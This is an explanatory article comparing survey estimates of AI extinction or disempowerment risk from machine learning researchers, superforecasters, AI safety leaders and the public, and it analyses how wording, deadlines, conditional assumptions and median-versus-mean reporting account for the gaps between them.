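# Comparing survey estimates of AI extinction risk across machine learning researchers, superforecasters, AI safety researchers and the public

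## Who has been asked about AI extinction, and what did they answer?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause the death of all humans, or of all but a very small number. There are no past cases from which to calculate its probability, so researchers have asked for estimates from scientists who publish on AI, forecasters with good track records, people who work on AI safety, and members of the public.

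The groups' estimates range from 0.38% to 25%, a factor of about 66. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that the median machine learning researcher gave 5% in October 2023. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (a person picked for accuracy in earlier forecasting contests) gave 0.38%, and the median AI expert gave 3%. College graduates in the US and UK gave 2% in a public survey attached to the same tournament. AI safety leaders who attended the Summit on Existential Security gave 25% in February 2026.

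These people did not all answer the same question. The 5% and 25% figures cover extinction or disempowerment, meaning a permanent and severe loss of control over humanity's future, which people could survive. The 0.38% figure covers only extinction. The summit's organisers did not mention AI in their question, so the 25% covers extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100, although people usually cite it as an estimate about AI.

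The 5% median is also out of date. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the 2023 survey, conducted another round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median doubled to 10%, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

In the table, ESPAI is AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI, and XPT is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. HLMI, or high-level machine intelligence, is ESPAI's term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

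| Group | Survey | Fieldwork | Answers | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Format | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | ESPAI 2023, general question | Oct 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or disempowerment, from AI | None | None | Percentage | 5% |
| Machine learning researchers | ESPAI 2023, long-run question | Oct 2023 | 2,704 | "Extremely bad", e.g. extinction | None | HLMI exists | Five percentages adding to 100 | 5% |
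| Machine learning researchers | ESPAI 2024, general question | Dec 2024 | 1,489 over three wordings | Extinction or disempowerment, from AI | None | None | Percentage | 10% |
| Superforecasters | XPT | Jun–Oct 2022 | 88 | Extinction, from AI | 2100 | None | Percentage | 0.38% |
| AI experts | XPT | Jun–Oct 2022 | 29 | Extinction, from AI | 2100 | None | Percentage | 3% |
| Nuclear and biorisk experts | XPT | Jun–Oct 2022 | 30 | Extinction, from AI | 2100 | None | Percentage | 2% |
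| General existential risk experts | XPT | Jun–Oct 2022 | 15 | Extinction, from AI | 2100 | None | Percentage | 4.75% |
| US and UK college graduates | XPT public survey | 2022 | – | Extinction, from AI | 2100 | None | Percentage | 2% |
| AI safety leaders | Summit on Existential Security | Feb 2026 | 59 | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | None | Percentage | 25% |

### The groups

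ESPAI surveys machine learning researchers who have recently published at a leading AI conference or journal. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues emailed authors from six such venues and 2,778 replied, each of whom saw only some of the questions. These respondents know the technology well, but most are not specialists in its dangers: about 10% said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. Grace and colleagues call them experts in AI research and "not AI forecasting". The 2024 round drew on the same six venues, and the survey team suspects that it under-represents staff at the frontier AI companies, who publish there less and less, as Portfolio reports.

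Superforecasters earned the name in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) explained that the two groups had different claims to knowledge about humanity's future, since superforecasters had a record of accuracy over short horizons and specialists had expertise in a relevant field. Despite that difference in record, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, also by the Institute, found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 short-run XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

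The XPT's specialists included people who work on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, and existential risk in general. Only 29 of them count as AI experts, so the 3% that writers often quote as "what experts think" is the median of a small group. The XPT also produced medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, but these are for extinction by 2100 from all causes together. The tournament's lead author discussed them in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

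*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the word "expert" even more broadly. It is a Delphi study, in which a panel gives ratings over several rounds. Its 272 international AI experts rated 24 AI risks, from environmental harm to weapons, and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual. These ratings don't necessarily show more alarm than ESPAI's 5%, because a financial loss above 100 billion US dollars was enough to count as catastrophic. An "expert" might therefore be a conference author, one of 29 tournament entrants or a member of a broad international panel, and a headline about what experts believe is hard to interpret without knowing which.

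There is no membership list of AI safety researchers, so surveyors find them through meetings, organisations and acquaintances. The 59 summit respondents, who agreed to the public use of their answers, were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, including people in policy and advocacy as well as technical research. In 2021 Rob Bensinger surveyed people working on long-term AI risk and published the answers as *Existential risk from AI survey results*. His 44 respondents gave a median probability of 30% that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems do not do what their deployers intended, which is a broader outcome than extinction. Most people take such jobs because the risk already worries them, so one would expect a high median from this group whether or not the worry is justified.

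Some individuals have also given estimates, though these can't stand in for a survey median. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has compared the odds to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has said at least 10%, according to smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Irving and Nanda spoke in interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research arranged through its own contacts. Palisade acknowledges that people with something to say were the most likely to agree, which could bias the estimates upward. Estimates could also be biased downward. One commenter on Bensinger's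 survey admitted to giving unusually low probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI when talking to people whom a high number might put off.

The public's answers are the least consistent of any group's. College graduates in the XPT's public survey gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about the same risk, the median was around 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. The two medians differ seven- or eight-fold, roughly as much as the estimates of AI experts and superforecasters in the XPT.

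Other pollsters do not ask for a probability. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% chose "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to a blog post, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The 53% is a share of respondents, whereas ESPAI's 5% is a probability estimate, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

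*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered ESPAI's general question. The researchers warn that the answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect the models' training data, including published expert polls, so the models do not count as a fifth group.

### Median, mean, condition and framing

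Nearly every headline figure above is a median, the middle answer when all answers are sorted by size. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean, the ordinary average, is 20%. The single high answer raises the mean to four times the median, but changing that answer to 99% would leave the median at 5%.

In the real surveys, too, most answers are low and a minority are very high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the mean answer to ESPAI's general question in 2023 as 16.2%, against the median of 5%. The mean and median can also change differently over time. On ESPAI's long-run question, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023 while the median stayed at 5%, which suggests that the change came from answers well above the median.

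ESPAI's long-run question asks for a conditional probability, which is the chance of something assuming that something else happens. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and then to divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of ever arriving, and extinction a 10% chance if it does, should answer 10% to a conditional question. With the same beliefs, they should answer 5% to an unconditional one, provided that less capable AI poses no danger.

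A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is asked, when its meaning stays the same. ESPAI found a clear framing effect in forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI was 50% likely, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI within fixed numbers of years. Both questions ask about the same beliefs, yet the 50% point was 17 years for the first half and 34 for the second. If answers drop when a surveyor removes disempowerment from the outcome and leaves only extinction, that is not a framing effect, because respondents have reason to give a narrower event a lower probability.

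### Percentage points and fold differences

The gap between 5% and 0.38% is 4.6 percentage points, or a factor of about 13. Both figures are correct, but the gap seems much larger as a ratio. People who report on these surveys choose one measure or the other and don't always say why. The Forecasting Research Institute, for instance, used percentage points when it announced that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI.

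Percentage points are a poor way to compare estimates when one is close to zero, because subtracting a very small number barely changes the larger one. The machine learning researchers' 5% is 4.6 points above the superforecasters' 0.38% (about 1 in 263). If the superforecasters had said 1 in 100,000, the gap would have grown only to 5.0 points, even though the estimates would be 5,000-fold apart. Ratios show that difference, and they also matter when people multiply probability by lives lost, which gives an answer 13 times larger with 5% than with 0.38%.

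Fold differences mislead near the ends of the scale. Estimates of one in a billion and one in a million differ a thousand-fold, but both mean "practically never". At the top of the scale, 50% and 90% differ less than two-fold, although the chances of survival they imply (50% and 10%) differ five-fold. Most group medians here lie between 0.38% and 25%, where neither problem is severe, so the comparisons below use fold differences.

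A more basic difficulty with either measure is that people may not estimate small probabilities reliably. Karger told 80,000 Hours that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the XPT's numbers might be too high or too low. If the 0.38% figure partly reflects how people handle tiny numbers, so does the 13-fold gap.

### Four possible sources of a gap

Two groups can report different medians because of wording, sampling, the method of summary, or real disagreement.

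Wording here includes the outcome, the deadline, any condition, and the form of the answer. ESPAI's general question includes disempowerment and has no deadline, while the XPT's covers extinction by 2100. The same person could answer 5% to the first and 1% to the second without contradiction.

Sampling covers who was invited, who replied, and when. Chance can also shift the median of a small group. Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% around the XPT AI experts' median of 3%, so a different 29 experts might have produced a median several times higher or lower. Timing seems to matter even in a large group, since ESPAI's median rose from 5% to 10% in fourteen months, though the later respondents were not the same people.

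Estimates depend on how the answers are summarized, mainly on whether a survey reports the median or the mean. The 1,321 answers in the 2023 ESPAI have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, a threefold difference from the same people answering the same question. Comparing one survey's mean with another's median therefore mixes this difference with any real disagreement between the groups.

There is good reason to think that some of the disagreement between groups is real, meaning that it would remain if everyone answered the same question, in the same format and at the same time, with answers summarized the same way and samples that fairly represented their groups. In the XPT, superforecasters and specialists answered the same question and argued about it for four months, but neither side materially changed the other's views, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability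 forecasts of existential risk*.

In March 2026, Kestin and Soares put an adapted version of the ESPAI question to people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, at least eight times ESPAI's 5%. They list five reasons for the difference: attendees selected themselves, they came from a different population, the wording was not identical, people picked from bands, and more than two years had passed. Three of these concern who was asked and when, and two concern the question, but we can't tell from a single comparison how much each contributed. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose to 70%. The question and the sample were the same both times, so the rise came from the event itself, whether through its arguments or the mood in the room.

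Wording can also hide disagreement. The summit's attendees gave an estimate of 25%, five times that of ESPAI's 2023 respondents, but for a period ending in 2100, while ESPAI's general question has no end date. A consistent person cannot give a lower probability for "ever" than for "before 2100", so if ESPAI's question also ended in 2100, the gap would be at least five-fold. The summit's question also included causes other than AI, and excluding them could only lower the 25% and narrow the gap.

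## What outcome does each question name?

People who worry about AI often express their estimate of the risk as a number called p(doom), but they disagree about what doom means. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Survey questions are more precise, but the outcomes they name range from the death of nearly everyone to a future much worse than it could have been.

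### The wording

The XPT has the narrowest outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Falling below 5,000 would mean the deaths of about 99.99994% of the world's roughly eight billion people. A disaster that killed 99.99% would not count, because it would leave 800,000 survivors. One reader of the results guessed that many forecasters had pictured losses of 99% to 99.99%, in which case their answers were too high for the question as written.

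The same forecasters also estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humans die within five years. That threshold is roughly 800 million deaths, more than any war or pandemic has caused, but it would leave most of humanity alive.

In ESPAI's general question, Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without specifying a death toll. The word "similarly" suggests that a mild or temporary loss of control shouldn't count, but respondents had to decide for themselves where the cutoff was. The long-run question left even more to their interpretation, because its worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", with extinction only as an example.

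The organisers of the 2026 summit asked AI safety leaders about "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Several leaders explained how they interpreted this, and their interpretations differed. One did not count a future in which human preferences still have a major influence as either outcome, even if humans as they exist today are gone. Another excluded a future in which humanity deliberately hands over to a successor species that keeps many of humanity's values. A third found permanent disempowerment hard to define, and wondered how much control most of us have over our time even today.

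In his 2021 survey, Rob Bensinger asked about the value of the future instead of survival or control. Respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because of too little technical research on AI safety. They separately estimated how likely this was because of misalignment, where AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended.

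An organiser of a similar survey reported its findings in a reply to Bensinger's results. Another commenter attributed that survey to a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, a centre at Oxford, and remembered answering it in August 2020. The survey used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, which covers the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and any permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential. The organisers attributed such a catastrophe to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. They included cases where humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of what it could have achieved.

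"Existential catastrophe" has a much narrower meaning in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on a 2023 project that followed up on the XPT. There it covers only extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Most people would call permanent AI rule over a rich and populous world an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, but it would not be one under this definition.

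### How the outcomes fit together

Some of these outcomes contain others, which limits the answers a consistent person can give. If the cause and the deadline stay the same, then:

- P(extinction) ≤ P(extinction or disempowerment)
- P(extinction) ≤ P(catastrophe)

The upper inequality is true by definition. The lower one is less obvious, but it holds because a slow decline without a catastrophe could not bring humanity below 5,000 people by 2100. Even if nobody had children and 10% of people died in each five-year period from 2022 onwards, about 1.5 billion people would still be alive in 2100.

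Both inequalities also hold for medians if the same people answer both questions and each person's answers are consistent. They need not hold between two different groups. One group can give 5% for extinction or disempowerment and another 10% for extinction alone without either contradicting itself.

A catastrophe can happen without "extinction or disempowerment", and the reverse is also true, so neither outcome has to be more probable than the other. AI could take permanent control of humanity's future without killing anyone, which would be disempowerment but not a catastrophe. An AI-designed plague that killed 15% of humanity but left the survivors in charge would count only as a catastrophe. So we can't rank all the outcomes from narrow to broad and use the ranking to work out how much higher each group's estimate should be.

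A drastic loss of value is usually the broadest outcome, since most people think that extinction or permanent disempowerment would waste most of what the future could hold:

- P(extinction or disempowerment) ≲ P(drastic loss of value)

The ≲ sign means "usually no greater than". In one exception, AI systems replace humans and build a civilisation well worth having, so humans are extinct but intelligent life from Earth has kept its potential. Bensinger's misalignment question also leaves out deliberate misuse, such as a group ordering an obedient AI to kill everyone, because the AI would be doing what its deployers intended. ESPAI's respondents should count that scenario, because their question covers extinction from "future AI advances" of any kind.

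The table applies the definitions to four scenarios in which AI is the cause and the event happens before 2100.

| Scenario | Extinction (XPT) | Catastrophe (XPT) | Extinction or disempowerment (ESPAI) | Loss of value from misalignment (Bensinger) | Existential catastrophe (2020 survey) | Existential catastrophe (2023 project) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes permanent control, but the population and economy stay large | No | No | Yes | Probably | Probably | No |
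| A disaster kills 15% of humanity, and the survivors recover within decades | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A disaster leaves 3,000 people, whose descendants eventually rebuild everything | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| People control AI that does as they intend, but use it so poorly that humanity permanently loses most of its potential | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

A disaster that leaves 3,000 survivors counts as extinction in the XPT even if humanity later recovers, because the XPT's threshold makes its definition slightly broader than the ordinary one. I doubt that many forecasters gave this much weight, but it means that even the narrowest outcome includes some cases that the others don't.

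### How much does a broader outcome add?

Ideally, researchers would ask the same people about extinction alone and about extinction or disempowerment, to measure how much of a gap between estimates comes from the outcome each question names. None of the main surveys did this. The XPT came closest, because its forecasters answered separate questions about catastrophe and extinction. These are the medians the Forecasting Research Institute published, with the ratio between them.

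| Group | Deadline | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 18 |
| AI experts | 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 4.5 |
| AI experts | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 |
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 24 |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |

By 2100, an AI catastrophe is four times as likely as extinction according to the AI experts, and between five and six times as likely according to the superforecasters. Because extinction always involves a catastrophe, dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives the chance that an AI catastrophe ends in extinction. That chance is about 25% for the experts and about 18% for the superforecasters. These figures are approximate, since a ratio of two medians need not match what any one person believes.

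The superforecasters' estimates for nuclear weapons are much further apart, at 4% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 0.074% for extinction, a 54-fold difference. They evidently think that a nuclear war would leave survivors, whereas an AI that could kill 10% of humanity might well be able to kill everyone. So there is no fixed ratio for converting catastrophe estimates into extinction estimates, even within one group and one tournament.

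The factor also varies within each group. The tournament rewarded forecasters for predicting other participants' answers. Among the fifth of superforecasters who did this best, the medians for 2100 were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a 21-fold difference. The five AI experts who did best gave 3% and 0.24%, about a 12-fold difference, though we can't conclude much from five people.

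It is tempting to conclude that adding disempowerment to extinction would also raise an estimate four- to six-fold. But the two broader outcomes add different things:

- P(catastrophe) = P(extinction) + P(a catastrophe that humanity survives)
- P(extinction or disempowerment) = P(extinction) + P(disempowerment without extinction)

The XPT gives an estimate of the last term in the upper line, but we need the last term in the lower one. One person might think AI will probably take over peacefully, while another might think it will cause terrible accidents but never be in charge. They could give the same answers to both XPT questions and very different answers to ESPAI's.

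Forecasters' arguments in the XPT suggest that the difference matters. Those who doubted extinction pointed out that killing everyone would be a huge logistical problem, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. These are good reasons to give extinction a much lower probability than catastrophe, but not to doubt that AI could take control. Other forecasters argued that people would see the risk of giving AI control over critical systems and so wouldn't do it, which does count against disempowerment. We don't know how the median superforecaster would have weighed these arguments, so the right factor could be well above or well below six.

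Rosenberg and colleagues collected some more direct evidence by asking 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, when AI would displace humans as the main influence on the course of events. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, but its median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the project defined narrowly as extinction or unrecoverable collapse, was 20%. If people "expect" something when they think it at least 50% likely, the typical concerned participant considered displacement at least two and a half times as likely as extinction or collapse. The sceptics' median date was 2450, so most of them did not expect displacement this century.

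Displacement is not quite the same as disempowerment, though. Under the project's definition, AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues note that some participants might not see this as a bad outcome, even though it sounds like severe disempowerment.

A more relevant estimate comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that if AI takes over, literal human extinction is about 25% likely over the next 300 years. This makes an AI takeover about four times as likely as extinction through a takeover. It is one person's guess, and the match with the XPT experts' four-fold ratio is probably a coincidence, since he was comparing different outcomes. Still, it suggests that people who take the risk of a takeover seriously might give answers several times higher when a question includes disempowerment. There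 is no equivalent estimate for superforecasters.

In ESPAI, the broader outcome did not get the higher estimate. "Extremely bad" should cover more than extinction or disempowerment, but Grace and colleagues found that only 38% of respondents gave it a probability of at least 10%, compared with at least 41% for extinction or disempowerment under every wording they tried. The medians were close, which they take as a sign that most people answering the "extremely bad" question had extinction or disempowerment in mind. That may be right, but respondents also had to divide 100% among five outcomes in that question, which could have lowered their answers.

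Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a much broader set of harms. Participants estimated the chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a 50% fall in population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, a ratio of about 1.3. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the groups' estimates were 20% and 0.12%, a ratio of about 170. The two questions differed in both outcome and deadline, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the smaller ratio.

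### Estimates of lost value

Bensinger invited about 117 people and received 44 replies, a response rate of about 38%. The people invited worked at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Bensinger also worked. Respondents' median estimates were 20% for a drastic loss of value from too little safety research and 30% for misalignment. The means were about 30% and 40%, respectively.

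The same people answered both questions and the outcome was the same, so the gap between 20% and 30% comes only from the difference in cause. Several respondents said they gave misalignment the higher number because, even if researchers solve the technical problems, the companies that build advanced AI might ignore the solution or apply it badly. One respondent gave 26% for too little research and 66% for misalignment, partly for this reason.

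A more serious problem is that people may have disagreed about what counts as a drastic loss. One commenter objected that answers to questions about falling short of humanity's maximum potential should be very high, because people are unlikely to set things up perfectly and small flaws could have huge effects on the future. If you take this literally, it is surprising that anyone answered below 90%.

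Bensinger replied that he had avoided asking about "less than maximum potential" for this reason, and that the word "drastically" rules out small losses. He wrote that losing one galaxy would not be an existential catastrophe, but losing 10% of all the galaxies we could reach would be. Other commenters pointed out that this threshold is unusually low. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential catastrophe" for cases in which most of humanity's potential is gone and very little remains. Bensinger accepted that his threshold was nonstandard, and thought it was perhaps good that he had left it out of the survey.

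I think Bensinger has the stronger argument about what his question meant, but the respondents' comments show that the objection still matters in practice. One respondent couldn't tell whether to include a future that is far better than the present but could have been drastically better still, and tried to compromise between a higher answer that included such futures and a lower one that excluded them. Another gave 50% for misalignment but added that it would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading.

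The 2020 survey produced lower estimates than Bensinger's, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23% among its 75 respondents. Its organiser pointed out in the reply that it counted catastrophes from misuse and bad governance as well as misalignment. That broader definition should have made its estimates higher than Bensinger's.

The organiser suggested several explanations. Some respondents may have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction despite the definition, and "drastically less than it could have been" may sound more likely than "existential catastrophe". Random variation or the mix of respondents could also have contributed. Five of the 27 respondents who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the 2020 survey, and MIRI's respondents gave a median of 70% for misalignment.

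When Bensinger removed MIRI's staff and everyone who had not named an employer, the median for misalignment fell only from 30% to 26%, still more than twice the 10% in the 2020 survey. So MIRI's staff explain little of the gap. The two surveys also differed in the other organisations they covered and in how people entered their answers, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining gap is due to the definition.

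### How definitions get lost

People who repeat these numbers often leave out the part about disempowerment. The omission begins in the ESPAI paper itself, where Grace and colleagues quote the full question but put it under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" Readers who skim the headings and captions will think the median researcher gave extinction a 5% chance.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says that more than half of AI experts see a one in ten chance that the technology "will cause our extinction". If this comes from ESPAI, it gets the outcome wrong, because respondents were asked about extinction or disempowerment. The share is also at the high end of the 2023 results, in which between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the wording.

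Academic writers also merge the terms, sometimes openly. *Extinction of the human species*, a review article, explains that existential risks include irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias as well as extinction. It then covers only the existential risks that relate to extinction, and warns that it may use the two terms interchangeably. That is reasonable within one article, but someone who quotes a figure from it could easily miss the warning.

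The Forecasting Research Institute is more careful than most, but it still describes some outcomes imprecisely. It lists Ord's 10% estimate for existential catastrophe from AI alongside the XPT's 3% and 0.38% for extinction, with a footnote explaining that Ord's definition is "strictly broader" and that his deadline is 2120. Ord's definition isn't strictly broader, because if only 3,000 people survived and they rebuilt everything, the XPT would count that as extinction but Ord wouldn't count it as an existential catastrophe. In a survey after the tournament, the Institute asked participants to estimate the probability of human extinction, assuming that human-level AI had arrived. The Institute's table labels the answers "AI Extinction Risk", although the question did not say that AI had to be the cause and had no population threshold.

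The safety leaders' 25% has also been quoted without its full definition. A comparison of survey estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum reports it as the median probability of human extinction by 2100, with no mention of disempowerment. The writer clearly knew about the problem, because in the same post they note that Bensinger's 30% is not a probability of extinction and correct another blogger who had presented it as one. The summit's organisers never asked about extinction separately, so nobody knows what the leaders' median would have been. One leader volunteered a figure below 10% for extinction alone.

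## How do deadlines and built-in assumptions change the estimate?

Two surveys can ask about the same outcome over very different periods. Someone asked in 2026 about extinction by 2030 has to consider the AI systems that companies might build in the next four years, while someone given no deadline has to consider everything AI might ever do.

Surveys also differ in what respondents have to assume. ESPAI's long-run question assumes that HLMI will exist. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience about the risk from "unimpeded" AI development, which excludes the possibility that governments slow it down.

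After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked participants to suppose that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a later survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions every few months. In May and June 2026, they gave one set of estimates assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress.

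The table sorts the main questions by deadline and assumption. The "2023 collaboration" is the XPT follow-up that brought together sceptics and people concerned about AI.

| Deadline | No stated assumption | With an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | XPT | LEAP (slow or rapid progress) |
| 2050 | XPT | LEAP (slow or rapid progress) |
| 2100 | XPT; 2023 collaboration; 2026 summit | LEAP (slow or rapid progress); XPT follow-up survey (human-level AI or very fast growth by 2070) |
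| 2200 | 2023 collaboration | XPT follow-up survey (human-level AI or very fast growth by 2070) |
| 100 years | One version of ESPAI's general question | – |
| 1,000 years | 2023 collaboration | – |
| None | ESPAI general question | ESPAI long-run question (HLMI exists); Harvard audience ("unimpeded" development) |

A calendar date also gets closer with each new survey. The XPT's forecasters had about eight years until the end of 2030, but LEAP's panel had four and a half. Even if nobody's views had changed, LEAP's estimates for 2030 should be a little lower than the XPT's.

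### Longer deadlines

Anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100, so a consistent person's estimate can stay the same or rise as the deadline moves back, but it can't fall:

- P(extinction by 2030) ≤ P(extinction by 2050) ≤ P(extinction by 2100) ≤ P(extinction ever)

Not everyone follows this rule. One XPT participant complained afterwards about forecasters who had thought an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050.

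The rule also holds for conditional questions if the assumption stays the same, but not if the assumption has a date that moves with the deadline. Suppose someone thinks companies could only build HLMI by 2035 if they cut corners, and that HLMI by 2100 would probably come after decades of safety research. This person could give a 20% chance of extinction by 2035 if HLMI arrives by 2035, and a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 if HLMI arrives by 2100. These estimates don't contradict each other because they are based on different assumptions.

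The rule doesn't determine how quickly an estimate should rise, and the XPT's two main groups disagreed about this. These are their medians for extinction from AI, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, with the gap measured both ways.

| Deadline | AI experts | Superforecasters | Fold difference | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 | 0.02 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 | 1.07 |
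| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 | 2.62 |

The people, outcome and format are the same in every row, but the ratio between the groups' extinction estimates falls from 200 for 2030 to 8 for 2100. How many times more worried the AI experts were therefore depends on the deadline. The gap in percentage points grows, and is over 100 times larger for 2100 than for 2030. The ratio for catastrophe also shrinks, from 35 for 2030 to about 7 for 2050 and 6 for 2100.

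The ratio shrinks partly because the superforecasters expected the danger to come later than the AI experts did. Subtracting the median for 2050 from the median for 2100 leaves 1.9 percentage points of risk in the second half of the century for the experts, or about 63% of their total for the century. For the superforecasters it leaves 0.35 points, or about 92% of their total. These figures are approximate because they come from differences between medians.

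Disagreement about timing can create a large ratio between the estimates of people who agree about the eventual risk. Suppose two people both think AI has a 10% chance of ever causing extinction. The first puts half of that risk before 2050, and the second only a hundredth. Their estimates for 2050 are 5% and 0.1%, a 50-fold difference, but they would give the same answer to a question with no deadline. The ratio would therefore fall to 1 as the deadline moved later. If they also disagreed about the eventual risk, it would stop falling before it reached 1. In the XPT, the ratio between the groups' estimates was still 8 at the last deadline, 2100, so the main results don't show how much further it would have fallen.

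The 200-fold gap for 2030 is also the least reliable of the three. It compares 1 in 5,000 with 1 in a million, and few people have any practice in telling such small probabilities apart. Among the forecasters who were best at predicting other participants' answers, the ratio rises and then falls instead of falling steadily. The top fifth of superforecasters gave medians of 0.0001%, 0.002% and 0.088% for the three deadlines, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.0003%, 0.08% and 0.24%, which are 3, 40 and 2.7 times as high. Only five AI experts were in that top fifth, so one changed answer could alter these ratios a lot, but they are a reason not to put much weight on the exact figure of 200.

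### Converting a conditional estimate

To compare a conditional estimate with an unconditional one, we need to know how likely the assumption is. If T is the deadline, then:

- P(outcome by T) = P(HLMI by T) × P(outcome by T, given HLMI by T) + P(outcome by T without HLMI by T)

The last term covers risks from less capable AI, such as an accident with a narrow system that designs viruses. If we set it to zero, the conversion is a single multiplication. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from any survey. They show the overall risk implied by a 5% risk given HLMI by 2100, for people who assign different probabilities to HLMI arriving by then.

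| P(HLMI by 2100) | P(outcome by 2100, given HLMI by 2100) | P(outcome by 2100) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 5% | 4% |
| 95% | 5% | 4.75% |

The assumption doubles the estimate for someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance, and barely changes it for someone who is nearly sure of HLMI. The difference would be smaller if the outcome could also happen without HLMI. If the person in the first row gave it a 1% chance in that case, their total would be 3% rather than 2.5%.

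The assumption of HLMI probably explains only part of the gap between the median of 5% on ESPAI's long-run question and the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38%. If it were the only reason for the difference, the superforecasters would have to think HLMI by 2100 was only 7.6% likely (0.38% divided by 5%). We don't have their estimate for HLMI, but the 11 sceptics in the 2023 collaboration, nine of whom were superforecasters, gave a median of 90% for "powerful AI" by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, counting only cognitive performance. HLMI has to do every task, including physical ones, so it should be less likely than powerful AI, but a drop from 90% to 7.6% is hard to believe.

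We can't convert ESPAI's 5% exactly, though, because the long-run question has no deadline T. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and judged its effects on humanity "in the long run". The formula uses the chance of a bad outcome by 2100 if HLMI arrives by 2100, but ESPAI's figure also includes bad outcomes and HLMI arrivals after 2100.

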